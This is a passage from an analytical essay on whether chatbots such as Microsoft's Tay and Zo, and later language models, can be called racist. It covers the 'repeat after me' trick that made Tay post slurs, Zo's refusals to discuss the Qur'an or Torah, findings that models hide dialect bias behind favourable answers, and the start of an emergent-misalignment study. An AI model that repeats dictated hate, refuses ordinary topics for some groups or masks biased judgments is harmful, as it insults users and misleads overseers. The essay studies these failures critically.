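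Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that Microsoft should have expected trouble even without these precedents. Ordinary software stays fixed after its release, so somebody on the team can usually trace an error to the code. Software that learns from the public keeps changing in ways its developers can't fully follow, and they know this before they release it. Microsoft's team may not have anticipated this particular abuse, but it should have expected Tay to do something unanticipated. The three had written in 2008 that ignorance of how such a program will eventually behave is itself an ethical lapse.

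Miller and colleagues' minimum standard for Tay was human monitoring, especially in the first 24 hours. Staff could have kept the offensive tweets from the public, and the attackers would not have known whether their efforts were working. This would have required a large staff or a much slower bot. Miller and colleagues would presumably have chosen the slower bot, since they say they prefer such programs "boringly predictable". They also call for starting with volunteers in a controlled environment, oversight like that of university review boards, openness about what developers don't know, and more testing than ordinary software gets.

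Microsoft could reply by pointing to the filters, user studies and stress tests that Lee had listed. Lee also wrote that the company had prepared for "many types of abuses of the system". That is a fair defence against the charge that nobody considered abuse. But Microsoft would also be conceding that it expected abuse and that only the specific trick surprised it.

The measures are hard to judge because Microsoft gave so few details. Sinders noted that Tay had prepared replies about Eric Garner but, as far as Sinders could tell, none about rape, domestic violence or Gamergate. Tay did have a stock reply about Gamergate by some point that day. Somebody at Microsoft had evidently considered how Tay might embarrass the company over race, which makes the gap around Hitler stranger. User studies would have helped little unless some participants were trying to break the bot, since people of different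 ages and backgrounds can all be polite to a researcher. Lee did not say whether anyone in the stress tests had acted as a troll.

The "repeat after me" trick reflects badly on Microsoft whether it was a built-in command or a habit Tay had learned, though a command would have been easier to foresee. If it was a command, Tay's capacity to learn had little to do with the dictated tweets, and the argument of Miller and colleagues mostly does not apply to them. But that is worse for Microsoft, because a tester could have found the problem in a minute by typing a slur after the command. Exploring Possibility Space attributed the command's survival to bad quality assurance. If Tay had learned the habit, a tester might well have missed it, but then Microsoft had released a program whose behaviour it could not predict, which is what Miller and colleagues object to.

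### Who answers for a bot that learns

A more philosophical defence of Microsoft starts from the same unpredictability. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could know what it would do and could control it. A machine that keeps learning while in use may act on rules that its maker did not write and could not predict. Blaming the maker would then be unjust and blaming the machine would make no sense, so nobody is responsible.

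David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, raised a similar worry about Tay in an April 2016 public-radio commentary, *Who's To Blame For Errant Algorithm?* Gunkel said that we usually blame designers because we regard technology as a tool, but that Microsoft's engineers obviously hadn't designed Tay to be racist. Gunkel found the company's apology unsatisfying. In Gunkel's view, Microsoft had taken responsibility only for failing to anticipate the outcome and had treated the hate speech as Tay's fault, like a parent who apologises for a daughter and puts her in a time out. Gunkel was right that the apology was narrow, but Lee had blamed the attackers for the hate speech, not Tay.

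Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, praised the same apology because a powerful company had set an example by accepting the blame. *Bot authoring is not tool building* accepts that a bot is an agent in the thin sense that it changes the world, but so are chemicals, and nobody holds them morally responsible. Bryson grants that a legal or moral system could make AI responsible for its actions, but thinks we would be foolish to adopt one. In Bryson's view, keeping the responsibility with people and companies is better for society, and also for any future AI that might suffer from its unequal position. On this account, we can choose not to create a responsibility gap. By contrast, Tony Veale, another maker of Twitter bots, had insisted at a symposium that anyone who held him responsible for his bots didn't understand agency.

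Bryson was also answering a colleague, Alex Champandard, who had warned that blaming bot developers would halt progress in creative AI and argued that nobody blames Photoshop for what its users make. Bryson replied that Photoshop is a tool for making things, whereas Tay was something Microsoft had made. If Microsoft had sold a kit for building bots and 4 percent of customers had built abusive ones, we might condemn those customers. But Tay was a single bot that Microsoft controlled and encouraged many people to talk to.

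This is a good reply, though it is weaker for posts that users dictated. When a user typed a slogan after "repeat after me," Tay was essentially copying it, but it still posted the copy publicly under Microsoft's name.

Matthias's argument barely applies to Tay in any case. Microsoft couldn't predict each tweet, but it could have slowed Tay down, held its tweets for review or switched it off sooner. Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide* calls it a fantasy that a bot is beyond human control once it is online, and says makers encourage it when they ignore obvious design choices such as word blacklists. The responsibility gap would be more troubling for a system that did lasting harm before anyone could notice.

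Matt Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, considered what the courts might do with such systems. Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, doubted that Quinn or Gervais would sue over a chatbot's tweets, but expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption. Blaming the people who "taught" a system runs into several difficulties:

- It may be impossible to tell where the system learned something.
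- If bad behaviour results from thousands of small contributions, it seems unfair to hold any one contributor liable.
- People may teach a system something bad without meaning to, or without knowing that it is observing them.

These reasons support putting the duty on developers even when nobody doubts that users did wrong. They are strongest if Tay blended many users' messages, and they barely apply to a dictated tweet because it has one identifiable source.

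Scherer also had some sympathy for developers. Rules of politeness vary between cultures and situations and change over time, so nobody can program all of them in advance. A system that can't learn bad things from people may also be unable to learn good things from them. This is the most serious practical objection to the design view. It is not a reason to keep a command that let users make Tay repeat slurs, since removing it would have lost only a minor feature. The objection matters much more for filters that keep a bot away from whole subjects.

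### Zo and the cost of blocking topics

Microsoft was cautious with Zo, the chatbot it released in December 2016. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported in Quartz in 2018 that Zo refused to discuss the Middle East, the Qur'an or the Torah, whether the user's remark was friendly, hostile or neutral, but would discuss Christianity. This caution did not always work. In 2017, in a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Qur'an was violent.

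Zo's refusals fit Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias better than Tay's insults do, because they consistently fell on the same groups. Zo would rebuff a Jewish teenager who mentioned studying the Torah but keep chatting with a Christian who mentioned church. Being snubbed by a chatbot is much less bad than reading that the Holocaust was made up, but Microsoft itself introduced Zo's bias, to avoid offence, and trolls had no part in it.

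*Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) examined the drawbacks of such blocking in wordfilter, Kazemi's free blacklist for Twitter bots. (Kenton O'Hara worked at Microsoft Research.) Wordfilter rejects a tweet if any string of letters in it matches an entry on the list. Some slurs are also the opening letters of innocent words, so the filter can block tweets containing "homogenous" or "Pakistan". Kazemi knew this and thought it worth losing a few words to be sure of catching the slurs.

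That trade seems reasonable for a bot that posts jokes, but in a bot that holds conversations, it could mean that a user can't say where her family comes from. Schlesinger and colleagues object that blocking the name "Pakistan" makes the country and its diaspora invisible. They also argue that deleting a slur doesn't remove racism, because racism doesn't depend on any particular word. A bot that avoids words about race also can't talk with people about their experience of racism.

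Schlesinger and colleagues' own conversation with Zo in September 2017 went wrong even though it contained no forbidden words. They told Zo about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, and asked it to look the group up. When they later asked what it thought, with a typing error in the question, Zo answered "Choctaw", the name of a people from the southeast of North America. The researchers suggest that Zo had connected the topic with indigenous peoples and produced the name of one. They also found that Zo recognized many white, male electronica bands but struggled with Black hip-hop artists. A blacklist can't fix either problem because it doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

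They want developers to collect varied conversations about race and train bots on those instead. This would take money, time and fairly treated workers, all of which they think the technology industry can provide. They oppose automating the collection because automation would reproduce whatever talk is already most common. The proposal is sensible, but they did not build such a bot, so their paper does not test it.

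Kazemi had tried something similar on a small scale with Two Headlines, a bot that makes jokes by swapping the subjects of two news stories. Kazemi explained in Autostraddle that some fans particularly enjoyed results like "Bruce Willis looks stunning in her red carpet dress", but Kazemi found these jokes, which were simply about a man in a dress, transphobic. Kazemi added a check that estimates the usual gender of each subject's first name and discards the headline if the two don't match, rather than blocking dresses or men. Kazemi admitted that the method was imperfect and still assumed two genders. Parrish was still grateful for it, because it meant being able to enjoy the bot. But Two Headlines makes only one kind of joke, so Kazemi could find out how it hurt people and fix that, whereas Microsoft wanted Tay and Zo to chat about anything.

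## Whether a program can be called racist

A company can design a chatbot badly without anything about it being racist, so showing that Microsoft was careless would not settle whether the headlines used the right word. "Racist" could describe a single tweet, the program that posted it, the company that ran the program, or the practice of releasing such bots to the public. Which of these it fits depends on what racism is, and philosophers disagree about that. In *Racism*, Peterson (2026) groups their theories by whether they locate the root of racism in people's beliefs and feelings, the way people treat each other, or the structure of a society.

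### Ill will

Jorge Garcia, a philosopher at Boston College, has argued since the 1990s that racism is in the heart. In *Wrongful Racial Discrimination in Moral Analysis* (2018), he describes it as disregard for people because of their race. Disregard includes hatred, complete indifference to how people fare, concern too weak to lead to action, and the kindness of someone who looks down on the people he helps. Only a person, or a group of people acting together, can have such attitudes. A law or an institution can be racist only indirectly, when somebody's racist attitude has "infected" it. This can happen when people design it, when they run it, or when they fail to repair it for racist reasons.

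Garcia discusses a rise in subway fares that hits Black passengers hardest, because they are poorer on average and rely more on public transport. The harm alone doesn't make the rise racist, but it becomes racist if voters or officials see the harm coming and do nothing because they care too little about Black people.

Tay had no will, good or ill, so on this account it could be racist only through someone else's attitude, most obviously that of the users who dictated slogans to it. Many of them probably felt the required contempt, though some may only have wanted to embarrass Microsoft. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Racism in the Heart* (2014), a set of lecture notes on Garcia's best-known article, reports that the theory implies racially offensive speech is racist only if racial hatred motivates it. Whether a tweet is racist would then depend on the motives of someone the reader never sees, which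 is hard to accept when the tweet denies the Holocaust.

Calling a belief racist can mean that holding it is characteristic of racists. Garcia's *A Volitional Account of Racist Beliefs, Contamination, and Objects* (2018) uses the same idea to explain how physical and abstract objects can be racist. Tay's answer about the Holocaust, "It was made up", is highly characteristic of antisemites. So even a theory that locates racism in the heart seems to allow that a tweet can be racist when nobody meant it.

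By Garcia's standard, Microsoft was racist only if its staff took less care because of the race of the people likely to be hurt. Nothing on the public record suggests they did, and the prepared replies about Eric Garner are slight evidence that they did not. Releasing such bots gets harder to excuse with each repetition, since a company that knows whom its bots insult and changes nothing is plainly indifferent to those people. But it may be equally indifferent to everybody, and Garcia's standard requires race to be part of the reason for the indifference.

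### Ideology and institutions

In *Racism, Ideology, and Social Movements*, Haslanger (2017) responds to the philosopher Tommie Shelby, who holds that racism is an ideology. In the definition Haslanger quotes, Shelby describes misleading beliefs and implicit attitudes about race "whose wide currency serves a hegemonic social function". By this definition, an idea about race is racist if it is misleading, many people share it, and its popularity helps keep one group dominant.

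An ideology belongs to a society more than to any one speaker, so it matters little whether the sender of a message believes it. Tay could spread racist ideology through tweets, as a printing press can through leaflets. Whether Microsoft or the practice of releasing bots counts as racist would depend largely on whether they made such ideas more widely accepted. On this view, a bot that politely repeated a familiar stereotype to millions of people would be worse than one that praised Hitler for an evening. Tay probably did little to make racist ideas more accepted, because its tweets were crude and the press reported them as a scandal.

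Shelby's account has trouble with racist ideas that never spread widely. Scott (2025), in *Putting Racism Back in the Head*, points out that if white supremacy had never spread beyond a small group, we would still want to call its members racists. A program that composes its own sentences raises the same difficulty, since it could produce a slander that nobody had ever believed about an ethnic group.

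Haslanger gives beliefs a smaller part, treating racism as a set of practices, attitudes, social meanings and material conditions that keep reinforcing each other. Peterson illustrates structural racism with redlining, in which American lenders refused credit to Black applicants because of their zip codes, which segregation had made a fairly reliable indicator of race. Many of the bankers may have felt no hostility and only followed industry custom, but redlining was still racist because it steered resources to white people. Cabezas, a philosopher at Temple University, says Shelby also recognises that institutions can be racist because of their impact.

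A program can have the same role in such a structure as the zip code rule had in redlining. Tay is a poor example because it made no loans and no single tweet had much effect on anyone's material conditions. Zo is a better example because its refusals repeatedly affected Jews and Muslims, although they lost only a chat.

Structural accounts of racism apply best to the practice of releasing bots. If companies regularly test bots only on people who are unlikely to be abused, the bots will keep harming the same groups, even if no one at the companies is racist. A company that kept doing this could be racist in the way the lenders were, but one launch is weak evidence of such a pattern.

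### Racist acts by people who aren't racists

The philosopher Michael Philips starts from actions, which suits Tay better than starting from attitudes or structures. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Offensive (Racist, Sexist….) Acts, Offensive Humor* (2008) sets out the definition. A person performs a "basic racist act" in either of two cases:

- The person acts in order to harm someone because of that individual's ethnic group.
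- Whatever the person intends, the act can reasonably be expected to mistreat someone as a consequence of belonging to such a group.

Mistreatment includes insult and ridicule, and an act can be mistreatment even if, by luck, it hurts nobody. The lecture notes describe a hypothetical man, Josh, who tells an ethnic joke to break the ice at a party and doesn't believe the stereotype behind it. It would be wrong to call Josh a racist, but the joke can still be a racist act.

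Users who dictated slurs to Tay for fun were in Josh's position, with a much larger audience. Under the second clause, whether Microsoft acted in a racist way depends on what it should have foreseen. Miller and colleagues argued that the company should have expected something to go wrong, but that doesn't settle the question, because an unpredictable bot might only have talked nonsense. Anthony Garvan's chatbot and Coca-Cola's campaign are more relevant, since users had already got racist text out of both. If those cases made racial abuse a reasonable expectation, then launching Tay was a racist act, even if the people who launched it had no racist attitudes.

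That sounds harsh, but Philips wants to judge acts separately from the people who perform them. The definition makes later launches easier to condemn than Tay's, because people now know what can happen. It doesn't cover the program itself, since Philips defines acts as things people do.

### Is it a category mistake?

Calling Tay racist might be a category mistake, like asking what the number seven weighs. Such a mistake describes a thing in terms that make sense only for a different kind of thing. Racists have beliefs or feelings about the people they despise, and Tay had none.

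New America comes close to this argument in objecting to headlines that called Tay a neo-Nazi or an anti-Semite. The essay argues that such words suggest a more coherent ideology than the bot had. Unlike a neo-Nazi, Tay didn't know even roughly what the Holocaust was and had no motive for denying it. It also expressed conflicting opinions of feminism within a day.

Scott gives the example of a white cyclist with poor balance who keeps swerving into pedestrians, all of them Black because he lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood. He may be reckless, but he isn't racist, because he would hit just as many people in a white neighbourhood. Tay's "repeat after me" command was similarly indiscriminate, since it would have made Tay repeat a recipe as readily as a slur.

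The usual reply is that people already call many mindless things racist. They say the literacy tests of the segregated South were racist without mistaking a test for a person. Scott agrees that the conditions for calling something racist depend on what kind of thing it is: we judge people by their attitudes, symbols by their history and associations, and algorithms by their outcomes. The "fourteen words" are racist in the way that symbols are, whoever or whatever posts them.

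The cyclist's excuse is also weaker for machines. By Scott's standard, a driverless car that failed to detect dark-skinned pedestrians would be racially biased even if there was nothing racist in its software. Tay is an intermediate case because it had racially biased effects on Twitter, but these depended heavily on what people typed, and it might have had none among politer users.

Those who defend calling Tay racist can also point out that its tweets insulted people whatever Tay was. This is mostly right, and even New America allows that the tweets expressed antisemitic views. People take an insult differently once they learn it came from a parrot, but someone who came across one of Tay's tweets could reasonably suppose a person had put the words there.

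The category-mistake argument therefore holds for only some words. "Racist tweets" is accurate, and "racist chatbot" is acceptable shorthand for a chatbot that produces them. "Neo-Nazi" is wrong because it names a person with a political creed.

The phrase "racist chatbot" may draw attention away from both Microsoft and the users. "Racist law" doesn't have this drawback because everyone knows that a law has authors, whereas a chatbot with a name and a teenager's voice can look like the sole author of its remarks. Only experiments can show whether readers take the phrase that way. Garcia makes a related complaint that theories that judge actions by their outcomes treat human conduct as mere physical events.

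### "Covertly racist decisions"

Scientists also use the word "racist" about AI. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues reported that language models produced negative judgments of speakers of African American English even when the prompts did not mention race.

The researchers adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They tested 12 models from five families, the newest of which was GPT-4. They gave each model short texts, some in African American English and some in standard American English, and asked what the writer was like. In the stricter version, the two texts in a pair meant the same thing, so any difference in the answers had to come from the dialect. For example, one text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream"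 and its partner began "I am so happy".

The adjectives on offer came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies that has recorded Americans' racial stereotypes since 1933. The researchers also asked the models about African Americans outright. These are the five strongest associations in each case:

| Who was describing whom | Adjectives |
|---|---|
| Americans on African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
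| Americans on African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4 on African Americans, asked outright | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4 on writers of African American English | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Hofmann and colleagues compared these lists using ratings of each adjective from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans recorded in the human studies. But when the question named African Americans, four of the five model families gave more favourable answers than any in those studies. In hypothetical decisions, the models also gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death.

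Race explains the models' answers better than grammar does. Scott describes a man who makes a similar distinction, saying he has nothing against Indians, only against people who eat strong-smelling curry, worship too many gods and speak with an accent. The natural response is to call him a liar, but nobody can sensibly call GPT-4 a liar on these grounds, so the evidence has to come from the pattern of its answers. Hofmann and colleagues checked whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, could explain the results, and concluded that neither could. The older models' adjectives also overlapped heavily with the stereotypes of 1933 and 1951, which were about Black people, not grammar.

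The title of the *Nature* paper applies "racist" to decisions, which fits Scott's standard for algorithms. The text of the earlier preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, goes further by attributing racism to the models themselves. According to the preprint, human feedback training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model to give more of the kind the raters prefer, teaches models to "superficially conceal the racism that they maintain on a deeper level".

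The experiment measured a difference between answers to two kinds of question, so "conceal" is a strong word for the result. A simpler explanation is that raters marked down rude statements about Black people but seldom saw what a model inferred from dialect, so the training changed the statements and not the inferences. In sociology, covert racism describes people who avoid talking about race while maintaining racial inequality. The models' answers resemble that behaviour, but they are not evidence of a wish to hide anything. Gupta went further in *ChatGPT and other AI tools are full of hidden racial biases*, an article for the magazine *Science News Explores* that begins "ChatGPT is a closet racist." That sentence presents a finding about decisions as a description of somebody's character.

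The philosophical accounts apply more clearly here than to Tay. An employer who read the study and then used one of these models to sort applicants could reasonably expect to mistreat Black candidates, so using it would be a racist act by Philips's definition. If many employers did the same, the result would look a lot like redlining. On Garcia's account, whether the act was racist would still depend on why the employer used the model.

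All 12 models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them several times, so the numbers don't measure how the assistants of late 2026 treat dialect. Testing a newer model probably requires more than asking what it thinks of Black people, since that question would have missed the problem in GPT-4.

### Whether newer models have attitudes

Tay contradicted itself within hours, so it is hard to say what attitude it could have had. Language models are better candidates for having attitudes. On one view, believing something is largely a matter of being disposed to speak and act as if it were true, and the models in Hofmann and colleagues' study had dispositions of roughly this kind. Single features of the dialect, such as "finna" for "about to", were enough to elicit the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features elicited them more strongly.

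But it isn't obvious which attitude GPT-4 would have had, since it called African Americans brilliant when asked about them and called the dialect's speakers ignorant when shown their writing. Psychologists would call this a conflict between explicit beliefs and implicit bias if a person did it. Levy (2016) argued in *Am I a Racist?* that none of the theories that define racism by belief, behaviour or feeling supports calling people with such a conflict racists. If Levy is right, GPT-4's answers wouldn't have made it a racist even if it had been a person.

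Scott is more willing to count implicit biases as racist. He defines a racist attitude as a partly cognitive attitude about racial groups that distorts what someone later thinks or feels about them. It needn't be a full belief, and it can be "about race" merely because it works like a stereotype. Scott doesn't apply this definition to language models, and judges algorithms by their outcomes alone. Still, whatever linked "finna" to "ignorant" in GPT-4 functioned in some ways like a person's stereotype.

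In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues against attributing any agency to language models. The argument is based on intentionality, the philosophers' term for the way a thought is about something. Keshet holds that a model's intentionality is derived, as a map is about a city only because people made it and use it that way. A model produces text by sampling from probabilities learned from data, which in Keshet's view involves neither choice nor commitment to what the text says. This objection would still apply to a more consistent model, because a map is perfectly consistent too.

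Keshet argues mainly against holding programs morally responsible, but racist attitudes may not require moral responsibility. Peterson describes a person raised in a society full of race "science", who may come to hold racist beliefs by trusting bad sources rather than through bad character. The case for excusing a model that learned from such sources is even stronger, so it could have something like a racist attitude in Scott's sense without being to blame for it.

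The case for having attitudes is stronger for GPT-4 than for Tay, and it would be stronger still for a newer model that gave the same answer however it was asked the question. In all these cases, the evidence supports only something that functions like an attitude. Whether that is enough depends on whether Keshet is right that real thoughts need more than the right pattern of behaviour, which no test of a model's answers can settle.

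## Whether a learning system reflects its data faithfully

People who doubt that a program can have racist attitudes often assume that any racism in its output came from outside. Those who called Tay a mirror or quoted "garbage in, garbage out" assumed this. The strict form of the idea is faithful reflection, in which a system's output shows its inputs in the same proportions and adds nothing. A looser form holds only that everything in the output has a source somewhere in the inputs. The looser form is easier to defend, but it doesn't make the system a mirror, because a system can take everything from its inputs and still exaggerate some of them.

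### Five points where output can depart from input

A chatbot's output depends on its training data and on users' messages. It can still differ from both, because people or software intervene along the way:

1. People choose which data to collect. A collection of tweets overrepresents those who tweet most.
2. The training procedure gives some examples more influence than others.
3. Developers set an objective, such as predicting the next word or earning high ratings.
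4. Once the system has estimated how likely each reply is, a further rule picks the one it gives.
5. Filters block some data before training and some replies before anyone sees them.

Weighting every example equally isn't neutral either. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on software that scores English learners' work, explains that standard training gives little weight to small groups. Training minimises the average error over all examples, so if learners wrote 5 percent of the essays, the software could misjudge most of theirs and still have a low average error.

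A system can pick up habits from its training objective as well as from its data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compares two language models' answers before and after preference training, in which another model scores answers by how much people would probably like them. After the training, the answers were longer and had more bold text and more paragraphs. This change reflects what the scoring rewarded rather than how often people write that way. Departures from the data can also be flattering, as when Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans and it responded with glowing adjectives.

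The way a system chooses its replies can change the proportions it learned from its data. Suppose 60 percent of the training examples complete "The engineer picked up" with "his bag" and 40 percent with "her bag", and the system has learned these proportions perfectly. If it samples in proportion, about 600 of every 1,000 completions will have "his". If it always picks the most likely completion, all 1,000 will. Many language models work somewhere in between, depending on a setting called temperature that developers can adjust. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares each probability and rescales the results, which gives "his" a probability of 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 percent.

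A system can score higher on accuracy by exaggerating a pattern in its data. Suppose 60 percent of the examples contain "his" and 40 percent contain "her", and a developer checks each completion against a fresh example from the same source. A system that samples in those proportions is right 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always picks "his" is right 60 percent of the time. A developer who cares only about accuracy will therefore prefer the system that never mentions a woman. Tay probably searched stored conversations and posted the top-ranked reply, which is closer to always picking the most likely completion than to sampling.

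### Human associations in word embeddings

The best-known evidence that learning systems reflect their data comes from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017). (Joanna Bryson had praised Microsoft's apology for Tay.) The paper examines word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, typically about 300, calculated from the words that appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

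Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure people's associations by timing how quickly they pair, say, flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. The researchers built an equivalent for embeddings. For each flower or insect, they took its average similarity to a set of pleasant words and subtracted its average similarity to a set of unpleasant words. They then expressed the difference between the flowers' and insects' average scores in standard deviations, with a maximum of 2.

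*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), the longer preprint by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, reports associations that nobody had programmed into a word embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text. The embedding associated flowers with pleasant words more than insects (effect size 1.50), and names common among European Americans more than names common among African Americans (1.41). It also associated women's names more than men's with family rather than careers (1.81). The researchers found a correlation of 0.90 between how closely the embedding associated each of 50 occupations with women and the percentage of its workers who were women in American labour statistics for 2015.

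This is good evidence that ordinary text can give a system racist and sexist associations without any trolls. The embedding also put the occupations in roughly the right order, which partly supports the view that a system reflects its data faithfully. But a correlation can't show whether the size of each occupation's gender lean is right. If the embedding had exaggerated every lean by half, the correlation would still have been 0.90.

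The preprint mentions that methods of this kind "substantially amplify the signal" in raw counts of which words occur together, and that an earlier pilot study using raw counts had found much weaker associations. Some of that amplification may be useful, because raw counts are noisy. Still, an embedding is a processed version of its training data. The data were also incomplete. Some African American names were too rare in the text, so the researchers had to drop them from the test.

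*Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* reports a weaker correlation with employment, 0.50, which Garg and colleagues got from an embedding trained on Google News. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also tried a Google News embedding, and its gender associations for occupations agreed closely with those from the web text. So the difference between 0.90 and 0.50 probably comes more from how the two teams chose and measured occupations than from the text.

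An announcement from the University of Bath used Google Translate to illustrate the practical risk. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", and the program translated the Turkish for "he or she is a doctor" as "he is a doctor" and the equivalent sentence about a nurse as "she is a nurse". The announcement correctly describes this as bias that the program learned from language, but always choosing the more common pronoun also exaggerates the imbalance, as in the 60 percent example. According to the announcement, 77 percent of American computer programmers were men, so a translator that always chose "he" for programmers would represent all of them as men.

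### Bias amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, tested the proportions directly. They used imSitu, a collection of photographs with labels for the activity in each and for the person doing it, and kept the 212 activities that people commonly perform. They trained a system to predict these labels and ran it on photographs it had not seen, which they assumed to have about the same mix of men and women. Then they compared the share of men in the training labels with the share in the predictions:

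| Activity | Men in the training data | Men in the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 33% | 16% |
| Serving | 40% | 12% |
| Tuning | 88% | 100% |

A model shows bias amplification when its associations are stronger than those in its training data, as in all three rows of the table. Amplification averaged 5 percentage points across all the activities and 7.2 points across those with the strongest lean in the training data. But only 45.75 percent of the activities showed any amplification, so the three striking cases in the table are not typical.

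The likely cause is that some photographs are unclear. A system that can't identify an object in a kitchen can guess "spatula" because spatulas are associated with cooking, and it can guess "woman" for the same reason. Each guess improves the odds of being right, but together the guesses make the system's totals differ from those in the data.

Zhao and colleagues then changed how the trained system chose its answers. They required the predicted share of men for each activity to stay close to the share in the training data, and had the system revise its predictions as a batch until they came closer to meeting this requirement. This reduced the average amplification by 40.5 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, and raised the predicted share of men in cooking to 20 percent. The training data had not changed, so a good part of the amplification must have come from the rule for choosing answers.

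The exact figures for these 2017 image systems are now of historical interest, but the measure has lasted better. *BRIDGE the Gap* defines amplification as the gap between two groups in a model's predictions minus the gap in its data. If human markers gave high scores to 40 percent of native speakers and 30 percent of learners, and the software gave them to 43 and 26 percent, the amplification would be 17 − 10 = 7 points. It would come from both overrating native speakers and underrating learners.

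*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Hall and colleagues that the conditions for amplification remain poorly understood. The audit compared the associations made by ClinicalBERT, an older language model for hospital notes, with those in the notes. The two disagreed in 65.6 percent of cases overall and in 80 percent of cases about Black patients. The audit therefore concludes that the model generated most of its bias rather than inheriting it.

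That conclusion may be too strong, because ClinicalBERT started from BERT, a general model already trained on books and Wikipedia. An association missing from the hospital notes could have come from those earlier texts. The audit is good evidence that the model didn't reflect the notes, but weaker evidence that it produced associations found in none of its training data.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues more broadly that language models don't faithfully reflect their data. It says that studies typically find stronger biases in the models than in the training data or the people who wrote it, and that many of these biases are growing with each generation of models. It also claims that some biases are entirely new, such as a preference for text by language models over text by people. Text written before language models existed could not have expressed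 this preference. But raters' judgments are also an input, and if raters rewarded a certain style, a model might favour any text in that style. The preference would then have an unintended human source.

The same paper describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. Decisions like these can end up in the next model's training data, and then even a model that reflected its data perfectly would partly reflect earlier systems.

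### LeCun and Gebru on a reconstructed face

In June 2020 two prominent researchers argued in public about whether biased data explain biased systems. The argument began over PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. PULSE searches the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that, when blurred, looks like the original photograph. Many different faces pass that test. On 20 June a Twitter user gave PULSE a blurred picture of Barack Obama and got back a picture of a white man.

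Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State, tweeted that the image "speaks volumes about the dangers of bias in AI", as Synced (2020) reported. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He explained that the network had learned from a collection of mostly white faces, and that training the exact same system on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African.

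Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, replied in tweets preserved by the AI Incident Database. She said she was tired of this framing and wrote, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She argued that harm has other causes too, and that scholars, many from the affected groups, had been explaining this for years without being heard. She did not deny that the faces were mostly white.

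LeCun replied that he had never said systems were biased *only* when data were. In his tweets, which the online AI magazine The Gradient collected in order, he listed several causes of bias: the data, the features a system uses, its architecture, its objective and how people deploy it. His list is close to the five points above. But he also maintained that data had become the main cause, because modern networks learn their own features, whereas engineers used to design them by hand and could build their prejudices into them. He argued that choosing one type of network over another would not by itself favour any group.

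The technical disagreement was narrower than the quarrel suggested, and there was some evidence on both sides. PULSE's developers agreed with LeCun that unbalanced data were to blame. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that when they trained the system on a more diverse set of faces, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 percent, which suggests that better data helped but did not fully solve the problem. A result from the artist Mario Klingemann counted against LeCun. According to The Verge's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Klingemann got more non-white faces from the same blurred picture and the same StyleGAN model by starting the search from different random points. He tried only one picture, which is not a proper test, but his result shows that StyleGAN could generate such faces and that PULSE's search had missed them.

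Another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, replied that if the system were trained on the whole American population, almost everyone would look white if it minimised the average error, while more people might look Black if it minimised the median error. I suspect he had the direction wrong. If 60 percent of the faces that fit a blurred patch are light there and 40 percent are dark, minimising the squared error gives a blend of the two, while minimising the absolute error gives light every time. But he was right that changing the objective can change the face even when the data stay the same.

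LeCun's preferred remedy was to show the network equal numbers of each group during training. Someone immediately pointed out that this is also a choice about the algorithm. The computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that LeCun's framing relieved designers of the duty to examine their own assumptions. Sinders had made much the same complaint about Tay.

Gebru's point about harm holds even if LeCun was right about PULSE. A program that reconstructed faces of every race equally well could still do harm if the police used it to identify suspects, because the face it produces is only one of many that match the blurred image. Gebru was talking about what such systems do to people, while LeCun was mainly explaining an output. The argument soon turned to manners and who should listen to whom, and LeCun announced that he was leaving Twitter.

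### Emergent misalignment

In all these cases the output at least resembled the training data for the task. In February 2025 Jan Betley, of the non-profit Truthful AI, and his colleagues reported a case where it did not. They took finished language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and trained them further on a small, specialised set of examples, a process called fine-tuning. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the set had 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw, and nothing in it indicated that the code was unsafe.

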